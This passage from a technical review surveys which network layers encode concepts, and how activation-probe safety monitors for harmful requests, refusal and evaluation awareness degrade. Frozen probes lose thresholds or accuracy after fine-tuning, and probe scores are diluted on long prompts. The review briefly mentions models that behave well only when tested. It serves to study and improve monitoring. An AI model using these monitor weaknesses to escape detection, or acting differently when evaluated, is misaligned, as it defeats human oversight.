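| Blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12 | 67.8 | 26.6 |

Four widely spaced blocks made a better target than ten consecutive ones. Neighbouring blocks are largely redundant. In the small Bootleg model, the average correlation between the outputs of adjacent blocks was 0.81, compared with less than 0.06 between blocks 1 and 12.

How much the hidden targets help depends on the rest of the recipe. Adding them alone to I-JEPA raised the accuracy of an attention probe from 62.3% to 69.3%, but removing them from the finished Bootleg recipe lowered it only from 74.4% to 73.9%. Yet a model trained with much the same recipe, with block 12 as its only target, reached 68.6%. One possible reason is that this model's target was the block's raw output, whereas I-JEPA's target is the output after a final normalisation.

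Whether a target works also depends on how patches are hidden. MAE hides randomly scattered patches, and when Lowe and colleagues gave it a target from block 4 or deeper, training collapsed. Hiding whole rectangles prevented this. In deep layers, neighbouring patches have similar activations, so a network can predict a lone hidden patch from the visible ones beside it without learning much about the picture.

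### The late decline and how a second target removes it

These scores come from the encoder's output, so they don't show where in the network the classes are easiest to read. To find out, Lowe and colleagues averaged each block's activations over all patches and tested them with a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which labels a picture by a vote among the labelled pictures with the most similar activations.

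In a small model trained to predict only the final layer, accuracy peaked at 42.5% at block 10 and fell to 36.1% at block 12. Adding any one of blocks 1 to 7 as a second target removed the decline. Accuracy then peaked at block 11 or 12 and was between 43.4% and 46.9% at block 12. Adding block 8, 9 or 10 instead lowered accuracy at block 12 to between 33.0% and 35.2%. Accuracy at block 12 was 24.7% with block 6 as the only target and 45.8% with both block 6 and the final layer as targets.

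The architecture, data and number of training rounds were the same in all these runs, so this is strong evidence that the target affects the depth curve. But the block where the classes were most readable shifted by only one or two blocks out of 12. Their readability at the last block changed much more.

Lowe and colleagues ran the same test on several kinds of trained model. The table gives the block where accuracy was highest or stopped rising.

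| Model | Target | ViT-B (12 blocks) | ViT-L (24 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | pixels | 12 | about 18–20 |
| CrossMAE | pixels | about 9–11 | about 18–20 |
| data2vec 2.0 | average of late layers | 7 | 14 |
| I-JEPA | final layer | about 9–11 | 24 |
| Bootleg, class token | every fourth block | 12 | 23 |

For data2vec 2.0, the peak is at a relative depth of 0.58 in both sizes. For MAE it moves earlier, from 1.0 to about 0.8, and for I-JEPA it moves later. So the peak's relative depth can change with model size even when the objective is the same.

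The models were similar in their early and middle blocks, except that data2vec 2.0 was ahead in the middle and the large I-JEPA lagged. Like the nine losses for image classifiers, these objectives differed mainly in their effect on the last part of the network.

Bootleg's lead also depends on which vector the classifier reads. In the large model, its class token reached 75.5%, but with activations averaged over patches, its best layer reached 61.2%, no better than I-JEPA's and below the 63.2% of data2vec 2.0 at block 14. Odonnat and colleagues likewise concluded that engineers should choose the layer and the vector within it together. Their best fixed rule was to read the hidden activation of the last feed-forward step in image models, and the normalised vector just after attention at a relative depth of 0.6 in language models.

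### Does MAE decline in its last layers?

Skean and colleagues reported that MAE's accuracy on the ImageNet classes rises all the way to the last layer. But Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024), in *MIM-Refiner*, tested every block of several masked image models and found that accuracy peaked in the middle of the encoder and then declined. The decline was steeper in larger models, especially ViT-L and the still larger ViT-H.

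Model size is the most likely explanation. In Lowe and colleagues' tests, MAE improved up to the last block in both 12-block models and declined only in the 24-block one. If Skean and colleagues used a small or base MAE, their result agrees with the others. This is a guess, because their paper doesn't give the model's size, the type of probe or how they combined the patches.

The type of probe could also matter, because a nearest-neighbour classifier can miss a concept that a linear probe detects perfectly. Suppose two cat photographs have the activations (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), and two dog photographs have (1, −0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Each photograph's nearest neighbour shows the other animal, so the classifier gets all four wrong. A linear probe that uses only the second number classifies them all correctly.

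Something similar happens in MAE. At the end of the ViT-L encoder, Alkin and colleagues measured 60.6% accuracy with nearest neighbours and 77.5% with a linear probe. With the larger ViT-H, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell to 58.1% while linear-probe accuracy rose to 78.2%, though the linear probes could also use the last four blocks together. Linear-probe accuracy might therefore keep rising with depth where nearest-neighbour accuracy falls. However, the type of probe can't fully explain the late decline, since Alkin and colleagues also saw it with linear probes for segmentation.

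The definition of the last layer also causes confusion. Lowe and colleagues list MAE among the models that peak before the output, although their base MAE does best at its last block. When they averaged over patches, its accuracy was much lower after the final normalisation than at the last block. Whether MAE "peaks before the output" can therefore depend on whether the researcher reads the activation just before or just after that normalisation.

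In a small or base MAE, the last block is a reasonable place to read object classes. In a large MAE, an engineer should also try the blocks from a relative depth of about 0.75 onward.

### Encoder blocks that do the decoder's work

Alkin and colleagues attribute the decline to the small size of MAE's decoder. As the encoder grows, the decoder eventually can't reduce the loss any further, and training shifts part of the reconstruction to the encoder's last blocks. They froze a trained MAE, attached a new two-layer decoder after each block and trained only the decoders. In the middle blocks, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose sharply while reconstruction error barely fell. In the late blocks, the error fell faster and accuracy declined.

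This resembles what happened in contrastive encoders without a projection head, whose last layers took over the head's role. A larger decoder might prevent this, but the evidence is mixed. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (2023) finds that a deep decoder such as MAE's can help linear probes on the encoder. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports that linear probes on small CIFAR-10 images do better when MAE has more encoder layers and fewer decoder layers. CrossMAE works well with a deeper decoder but still declines in its later blocks.

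Alkin and colleagues instead trained the finished encoder for another 20 to 30 passes through the data, with contrastive heads attached to its last third. Nearest-neighbour accuracy at the last block of the large MAE rose from 60.6% to 81.5%, and the later blocks became worse at reconstruction, as the explanation predicts. Most of the gain came from the new objective, not the heads on hidden blocks. In a ViT-H version of data2vec 2.0, a single head on the last block raised accuracy from 48.0% to 80.7%, and 12 heads raised it to 82.3%.

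### Longer training and video

Training a model to predict only the teacher's final layer can appear to work for a long time. Lowe and colleagues trained small models for up to 1,200 passes through ImageNet. When block 12 was the only target, the loss kept falling, but in the long runs nearest-neighbour accuracy eventually dropped and the activations shrank into fewer directions. The teacher follows the student, so the prediction task becomes easier as both lose information.

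With four targets, accuracy kept improving even though the total loss rose from about 0.32 to 0.38 over the last 500 passes. During training, the loss for block 12 fell from 0.38 to 0.16, while the loss for block 8 rose from 0.30 to 0.54. The early and middle blocks had developed more varied activations, which are harder to predict. As with the contrastive models, the training loss poorly predicted how readable the classes were.

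The video models in *LayerLock* (2025) instead change targets during training, predicting shallow features first and then progressively deeper ones as more of their layers are frozen. The paper reports that this avoids collapse and improves performance on both recognition and tasks that depend on fine detail.

Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, also train a video model to predict several of the teacher's layers, a technique they call deep self-supervision. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), this helps local spatial information reach the final layers. They also compute a loss on both visible and hidden patches, and use a predictor that reads several of the student's layers.

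Giving the predictor direct access to the student's early layers should weaken the pressure on the student's final layer to carry early features. When Lowe and colleagues added this access to Bootleg, the segmentation score fell slightly, from 26.6 to 26.1, but linear probe accuracy on the ImageNet classes rose from 67.8% to 69.6%. Adding the loss on visible patches lowered accuracy to 58.0%. The complete V-JEPA 2.1 objective reached only 54.8% with Bootleg's training settings. Lowe and colleagues infer that the objective's advantages depend on V-JEPA 2.1's own video recipe, so this test is weak evidence of how well the original works on video.

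### Tying one layer to another network

Bootleg's targets come from a copy of the network itself. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) took them from a different network and attached the loss to a layer of their choice. Their method, REPA, applies to image generators that learn to remove noise. During training, such a generator receives a mixture of a clean image x and random noise ε,

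x_t = (1 − t)x + tε,

and predicts ε − x, from which it can recover the clean image. (In practice, x is a compressed version of the picture.)

Ordinary generators learn about object classes without any labels. In the generator SiT-XL/2, linear probes for ImageNet classes were most accurate at layer 20 of 28, a relative depth of 0.71. Accuracy fell quickly after that, and was well below DINOv2's throughout. Yu and colleagues suggest that the last layers have to shift from representing object classes to representing fine image detail, much as they do in a large MAE.

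REPA adds an auxiliary head at one layer. For each of N patches, a small projection network g turns the generator's activation h_n into a prediction of y_n, the final activation of a frozen encoder such as DINOv2 for the same patch of the clean image. The total loss is

L = L_noise − λ · (1/N) Σ_n sim(y_n, g(h_n)),

where L_noise is the ordinary loss, sim measures similarity, for example by the cosine, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The generator sees only the noisy image, so the chosen layer has to work out what the encoder would compute from the clean one.

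With the extra loss at layer 8, the generator's probe curve came much closer to DINOv2's at every noise level the researchers tried. They also varied which layer of a 24-layer generator carried the extra loss. Each row of the table is a separate network, with the linear probe on that layer. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Without REPA, FID was 18.8.

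| Layer with the extra loss | Relative depth | Probe accuracy at that layer (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 66.2 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 68.1 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 68.6 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 69.4 | 11.2 |
| 14 | 0.58 | 70.0 | 11.6 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 71.1 | 12.1 |

An auxiliary loss can make object classes readable as early as a quarter of the way through a generator. Applying the loss at a later layer gives slightly better probe results but worse images, probably because fewer layers are left to produce detail. The rows don't show how probe results change with depth within any single network, and the comparison includes no probe on the ordinary 24-layer generator, so it doesn't give the exact gain at each layer.

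The projection network has hidden layers, so the loss doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work at the chosen layer. Probe accuracy there also depends on the encoder that supplies the targets. With the loss at layer 8, accuracy was 57.3% with an MAE encoder, 68.1% with DINOv2 and 68.8% with SigLIP.

In principle, a developer could use such a loss to choose in advance which layer a monitor will read. None of these experiments tested this with a language model or a safety concept. It would require a second network whose activations already encode the concept well, and for deception, such a network may be as hard to find as a good monitor.

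## When the objective changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token of ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example answers. Preference training then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. An engineer who fits a probe after one stage needs to know whether it will still work after the next.

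### Which layers change most

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how far activations move in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, including BERT-style encoders, next-token transformers, Mamba and a recurrent network. The runs trained the models further on Wikipedia sentences. Some continued the original objective, some masked whole spans of text, and others used SimCSE or Barlow Twins, which train on matching pairs, much as SimCLR does for images. Billa passed the same 290 inputs through the model before and after each run, averaged the activations over tokens, and compared the two sets at seven relative depths.

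The comparison uses *Procrustes distance*. Let X and Y be matrices of a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, with one row per input. Billa subtracts the average row from each matrix and scales it so that its squared entries add up to 1. The distance is

Δ = min_R ‖X − YR‖,

where R can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 0 if the two sets of activations match after a rotation, and √2 if they have no linear pattern in common.

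Suppose a layer gives a harmful request the activation (1, 0) and a harmless one (−1, 0), and fine-tuning changes these to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Procrustes distance between the old and new activations is 0, because a quarter turn makes them match. But a probe that reads only the first number now gives both requests the same score. Procrustes distance measures how much the activations have moved relative to one another, so a probe trained before fine-tuning can fail even when the distance is 0.

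Billa fitted a straight line to the seven distances in each run. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs without special control of the update sizes, so change generally grew towards the output. In 38 of these runs, Billa had frozen the lower half of the layers, which favours a positive slope, but the others show the same pattern. The slope can be positive even when a middle layer changes most. When Billa trained Pythia-160M with SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 near the input, about 1.2 in the middle and 0.57 at the last layer.

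The last layer accounted for about 42% of the change in BERT-base and 98–99% in GPT-2, measured by one minus CKA. CKA is insensitive to small changes, so it exaggerates how concentrated the change is in the last layer. The last layer's share of the summed Procrustes distances was 27% in BERT-base and 62% in GPT-2 when the two models continued training on their original objectives. GPT-2's middle layers therefore changed more than the CKA figure suggests.

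The slope also tended to be steeper when the new objective was less like the original one. Billa measured this difference before fine-tuning by comparing the gradients of the two losses at the final activation. The difference correlated positively with the slope in eight of nine models. In BERT-base, for example, the average slope was 0.26 for masked-token training and 0.53 for SimCSE.

### Equalising the size of the updates

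Later layers might change more simply because they receive larger gradients. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's weight update after each training step so that

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001.

If a layer's weights have a norm of 50, an update of norm 0.2 shrinks to 0.05, and an update of norm 0.01 grows to 0.05. Each update keeps its direction.

The table gives the slope with ordinary updates, then the slope with equalised updates. In a sequential block, the feed-forward step reads the output of the attention step. In a parallel block, both steps read the same input and the model adds their outputs.

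| Model | Blocks | Original objective | Masked spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.27, 0.24 | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.55, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.67 |
| OPT-125M | sequential | 0.21, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.39 | 0.33, −0.23 | 0.30, 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | sequential | 0.51, 0.61 | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.85, −0.01 | 0.65, 0.38 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | 0.13, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.02 | 0.42, −0.11 | 0.28, −0.24 |
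| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.27, 0.16 | 0.31, 0.16 | 0.40, −0.15 | 0.28, −0.16 |

The models with sequential blocks kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases, and both exceptions used SimCSE. Among the models with parallel blocks, only CodeGen kept a clear slope, and only for the two objectives that don't use matching pairs.

Where the slope remains, larger updates near the output can't be its only cause. Equal changes to the weights could also add up with depth, because each activation reflects the changes in all the layers below it as well as its own. The slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the late layers have a special role.

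The lost slopes are harder to interpret. Billa explains that contrastive losses send almost no gradient to the lower layers of next-token models, so the control magnifies tiny updates that are mostly noise. In OPT-125M with SimCSE, equalising the updates raised the Procrustes distance near the input from 0.009 to 1.19, out of a maximum of 1.41. The early layers had lost most of their original arrangement, so this run is weak evidence about the cause of the slope in ordinary training. Pythia's slope of zero on its original objective is also misleading, because the distance rises from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at a relative depth of 0.4, then falls to 0.48 at the end.

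The difference between block types did not hold in larger models. With equalised updates and next-token training, the slope was 0.10 in OPT-1.3B and 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B, the reverse of the order in the small models. Gradient size seems to explain part of the pattern, but how much depends on the model and the objective. Billa didn't test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and the distances don't measure whether an old probe still works.

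### Old probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's instruction-tuned model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

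The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests, with alarming words in both kinds. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompt that were missing from their training data. Tsatsos also measured the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one in each model, and the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

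| Base model | Old probe on base | Distilled: angle | Old probe | New probe | Instruction-tuned: angle | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

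The probe columns give AUROC. The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the old probe lost at most 0.011 and sometimes did better on the successor. A new probe, trained on the successor at the same layer, beat the old one in all eight cases, so the concept was still linearly readable at that depth.

The rotation appeared at every layer. When Tsatsos used the base model's direction as a simple classifier, the worst loss at any layer was 0.030. Directions for unrelated labels, such as arbitrary divisions of the prompt types, rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

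The study used only 450 prompts, too few to rule out AUROC losses of a few hundredths. On 1,974 separate prompts from OR-Bench, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The probes were much less accurate on these prompts, even on the base models. They scored 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a classifier that used only the text, so part of what transferred was probably sensitivity to alarming language.

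### How a direction can rotate without breaking the probe

Suppose each of a base model's activations consists of two numbers. Safe prompts centre on (−1, 0) and unsafe prompts on (1, 0), and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres are 2 standard deviations apart on the first number, so a probe that reads only that number has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

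If fine-tuning rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ without changing its length, the separation along the old probe's direction shrinks to cos θ times its original value. At 30°, 87% of the separation remains, and the probe's AUROC falls only to 0.89. The AUROC is 0.76 at 60° and 0.5, or chance level, at 90°.

The direction can also rotate because fine-tuning adds a new difference and leaves the old one unchanged. If the centres move to (−1, −0.58) and (1, 0.58), the angle is again 30°, but the first number is unchanged and the old probe still scores 0.92. A new probe that uses both numbers scores 0.95. Tsatsos's results look more like this case, since the old probes did about as well as before and the new ones did slightly better.

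On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the new probes' separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles alone. The old probes can exceed that expectation if the added difference lies along a direction in which prompts of the same kind also vary widely. In the example, raising the standard deviation of the second number to 2 makes it less useful to a new probe, and the old probe then keeps 96% of the new one's separation. Tsatsos treats the excess as an exploratory finding because it rests on four model families.

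### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Fine-tuning can also make a probe's threshold unreliable without changing its AUROC. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 to the first number for every prompt in the example. The AUROC is still 0.92, but a threshold that used to flag 1% of safe prompts now flags 9%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes on publicly released models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. In eight of nine tests on updates of base models, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled.

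The largest increase came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, which raised the share of harmless prompts the probe flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%. Later, updating the instruction-tuned model from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC barely changed in either the first case (0.917 to 0.911) or the second (0.978 to 0.973), so checking it alone would have missed both failures.

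Supervised fine-tuning seems to disturb the threshold more than later stages do. In OLMo-2, it made the share of harmless prompts that were flagged 5.9 times as large. Preference training and the final reinforcement learning stage each multiplied that share by less than 1.1. However, the supervised stage also introduced a chat format, which could account for part of the increase. According to Shire and Kim, a concurrent study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3-4B also finds that most of the gap between old and newly fitted probes appears after the supervised stage.

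The training data matter too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. After 25 steps on general instructions, the worst layer flagged 1.6 times the intended share of harmless prompts, compared with 21 times after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. At the probe's own layer, the average activation had moved almost perpendicular to the probe's direction (cosine 0.04), but it had moved so far that the small component along that direction still shifted the scores considerably.

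The threshold is easy to repair. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and set a new threshold, without new labels. This brought the share flagged back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine tests on base models. Detection may still be worse than before. With the new threshold, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the first Mistral update, compared with 40% on the base model.

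### Fine-tuning that damages the ranking

Other studies found larger losses in AUROC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes for four concepts at six layers of two instruction-tuned models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, but in only 2% after quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The losses after fine-tuning appeared at most depths, so reading an earlier layer wouldn't reliably have avoided them.

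How often probes degraded varied widely by concept. Across all the updates, probes for private information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, those for harmfulness in 36%, those for high stakes in 21%, and those trained on XSTest in only 8%. Tsatsos also used XSTest, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, small amounts of refusal training lowered the AUROC of standard XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B by about 8 to 10 points.

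Probe design may explain some of the remaining difference. Duan read only the last token and used the same six layers throughout. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, averaged over several tokens and selected a layer that worked well before the update. In Shire and Kim's main tests, the AUROC at the selected layer never changed by more than 0.006. At other layers of the base models it fell by as much as 0.106, or 0.157 when they used a weaker penalty on large probe weights. A carefully chosen layer and a stronger penalty may therefore make a probe more durable, although no study has isolated these effects.

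The concept usually remained readable after the old probe failed. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair method needed no labels. It ran prompts through the original and updated models and fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 damaged cases, counting a case as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or returned to an AUROC above 0.70.

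### Truthfulness, refusal and reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning can preserve one concept's direction and replace another's. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base Llama-3.1-8B with its fine-tuned versions. The paper's truthfulness probe used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at one layer. On six datasets, the base model's probe was within four percentage points of the accuracy of the fine-tuned models' own probes.

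They also tested which layers the models use to judge a statement. While a model processed a false statement, they replaced its activations at each layer and position in turn with those from the same place in a true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". The resulting maps of where this changed the answer correlated at about 0.98 or higher between the base and fine-tuned models. This is some of the strongest evidence that post-training can leave a concept at the same depth, because it comes from interventions across all the layers.

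The refusal direction, by contrast, transferred poorly from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. When Du and colleagues added the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction to its activations, it refused every harmless request, but with the base model's direction it refused only 8%. Removing its own direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction lowered them only to 95%. The direction from the model that had received only supervised fine-tuning worked much better than the base model's. Adding it made the instruction-tuned model refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests to 36%. Much of the new direction had therefore formed by the end of the supervised stage.

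The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so post-training had largely created the refusal behaviour. Engineers should be more cautious about reusing a base model's probe for behaviours like this than for truthfulness. Recognising a harmful request also differs from deciding to refuse it, which is why Tsatsos's probes could transfer even though the refusal direction did not.

There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models trained from the same base models using only reinforcement learning. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Because these models had barely changed, they are a weak test of the effects of longer training. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically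 checkable rewards preserves the overall arrangement of activations and what linear probes can read, but rearranges close neighbours and shifts the coordinates.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Li et al.) found that this kind of reinforcement learning compresses the activations, while supervised fine-tuning and preference training expand them. The paper describes compression during pretraining as keeping the variation along the dominant directions and shrinking it along others. If long reinforcement learning does the same, it could weaken a monitor whose concept depends on one of those other directions, even if most other probes still work.

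## Activation monitors on a new architecture

An old probe can keep working after further training because the updated model starts from the old model's weights. A model with a new architecture doesn't start from those weights. Its activations may have a different length, in which case the old probe can't run on them. Even if the length is the same, there is no reason to expect the old probe's direction to encode the same concept. The engineer has to choose a layer again and usually has to fit a new probe.

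### How monitors get their layer today

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for their high-stakes probe using an early version of the probe. They then kept that layer while comparing six ways of combining the positions in a conversation. The simplest versions use only the last token, the average over all tokens or the highest-scoring token. The attention probe, which they selected, computes

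f = Σ_j exp(q·a_j)(v·a_j) / Σ_j exp(q·a_j),

where a_j is the activation at position j, v gives each position a score and q determines how much that position counts. The versions that take every token into account did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, while the last-token version was consistently poor. Layer 31 may not be the best layer for the attention probe, since the best layer can depend on how the probe reads it.

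*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed monitors that Google has deployed. The probes read one fixed layer "from the middle of the model". Most of the work went into the training data and ways of combining information across token positions. The best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

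Comparing all the layers need not take much computing, because a single run of the model produces the activations of every layer. The main constraint is storage. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so one position at all 80 layers takes about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes per number. If the probe uses one averaged activation per layer, 10,000 conversations take about 13 gigabytes. An attention probe needs the activations at every position, so a single conversation of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.3 gigabytes. An engineer can therefore compare all the layers with an averaging probe, which needs less storage, and then repeat the comparison with the final probe design at a few promising layers.

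### What a wrong layer costs

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, fitted probes at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B to detect *evaluation awareness*, the model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave well only when tested. The researchers used six training sets and kept the best layer for each. The four best probes were all at layer 23 or 24, with AUROCs between 0.794 and 0.829. A classifier using only prompt length reached 0.584.

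The paper also cites an AUROC of 0.642 at layer 71 as evidence that later layers are worse. But this score appears to come from a probe trained on different data, and layer 71 was the best of the 80 layers for that probe. The gap between 0.829 and 0.642 therefore reflects the difference in training data as well as the choice of layer.

Other sweeps suggest that the accuracy lost by probing at the wrong layer varies enormously. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B (0 to 25). The prompts were simple completions such as "Paris is the capital of", so much of this accuracy may come from vocabulary, and a probe for a concept like that works at almost any layer.

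In audio, the choice of layer matters much more. *Listening at the Right Layer* compares encoders trained in several ways and finds that using the final layer loses at least 10 points in about half of the encoder-task combinations. The largest losses are between 24 and 38 points. For video, *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on recognising and grouping activities. Scores averaged 2.49 points lower at the final layer than at the best one. The largest drop was in the grouping score of Gemma 4 E4B, which was 17 points lower at the final layer than at layer 13.

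### What a shift in inputs costs

A layer sweep normally uses data like the probe's training data, so it doesn't show how well the probe will work on different inputs. For example, researchers trained the Gemini probes mostly on short prompts, because training on long ones cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Earlier probe designs trained this way failed on long prompts.

The simplest cause is dilution. Suppose a probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens a score of 6 and every other token a score of −1, and flags a prompt when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.4 and the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear in a prompt of 10,000, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses it. Probing a better layer might double the harmful tokens' scores to 12, but the average would still be −0.97.

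Attention probes can give the harmful tokens more weight, but on long prompts they flagged too many harmless ones. The paper's MultiMax probe instead takes the highest score from each of several scoring directions v_h and adds them up:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j),

where y_j is the activation at position j after a small network has processed it. In the example, the highest score is 6 however long the prompt is. MultiMax generalised better to long prompts, but a new design alone wasn't enough for other shifts, which also required more varied training data.

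McKenzie and colleagues trained the high-stakes probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on medical dialogues, tool use and other material. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B.

These losses come from different monitors and measures, so they don't show whether the layer or the inputs matter more in general. They do suggest that if the monitor will have to read long conversations, the validation data for a sweep should include some, even if the training data doesn't. Otherwise the engineer may select a layer that is best only for short prompts.

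Both teams also send the probe's uncertain cases to a language model. When it sent on about 8% of cases, the Gemini system had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. If the probe's errors are mostly among its uncertain cases, using a slightly worse layer may send more cases to the language model instead of causing more mistakes.

### Differences between concepts in one model

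An engineer could locate one concept in a new model and put all the monitors at that depth only if every concept peaked there. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) examines four concepts in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). For each concept, it identifies the layer at which the average probe score for positive examples rose most steeply. The table gives this layer, its relative depth and the probe's accuracy there.

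| Concept | Gemma-2-2B: layer (depth) | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: layer (depth) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 (0.54) | 88.2% | 1 (0.06) | 55.2% |
| Reasoning over several steps | 15 (0.58) | 87.6% | 9 (0.56) | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 (0.81) | 80.1% | 15 (0.94) | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 (0.85) | 90.0% | 14 (0.88) | 90.9% |

Within Gemma, the four concepts span 0.31 of the network's depth. Reasoning and toxicity, the two concepts that probes could read fairly well in both models, differ in relative depth by only 0.02 and 0.03 between the models. The large difference for truthfulness means little, because the probe for Llama was barely better than guessing.

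The layer where the average probe score rises most steeply isn't necessarily the best place for a monitor. Activations in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, which could raise the average score without improving how well the probe separates the classes. Palit and colleagues found that toxicity was already linearly readable in the early layers of both models. Features in Gemma's first layer that respond to insults and expletives explained much of the probe's score. Placing the monitor as late as layer 22 would gain little if the task were just to detect toxic words.

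Results for Llama-3.3-70B cover two safety concepts. Evaluation awareness was easiest to read at a relative depth of about 0.3, and cross-validation selected a relative depth of 0.39 for the high-stakes probe. This gap is smaller than the one between Palit and colleagues' concepts, but the two probes also differed in their training data and in how they combined tokens.

Small differences in rank are not very reliable. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four language models for 16 kinds of task, such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation. The broad division into early, middle and late was fairly consistent, but the exact ordering depended on how Bouwens scaled the activations before fitting the probes. The rank correlation with the default ordering was only 0.287 for unscaled activations and 0.101 when each activation was scaled to the same length.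 With 215 prompts, the study couldn't reliably establish a finer ordering.

### Differences between architectures

Speech recognition offers a broader comparison, because two architectures, the transformer and the Conformer, are in common use and perform about equally well. A *Conformer* is a transformer with an added convolution in each block, which combines neighbouring moments of sound. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to 24 speech encoders across both architectures. Probes for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, did best on average 21% of the way through the layers in Conformers and 49% in transformers. The paper attributes most of this difference to architecture.

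Its results for individual models suggest a different explanation. Twelve of the 17 transformers are versions of Whisper, which was trained on labelled speech to perform several tasks in many languages. The next table separates the Whisper models from the other five.

| Encoders | Number | Average depth of the phoneme peak | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformers | 7 | 0.21 | 0.06–0.34 |
| Whisper | 12 | 0.57 | 0.25–0.80 |
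| HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM | 4 | 0.17 | 0.00–0.50 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 1 | 0.90 | – |

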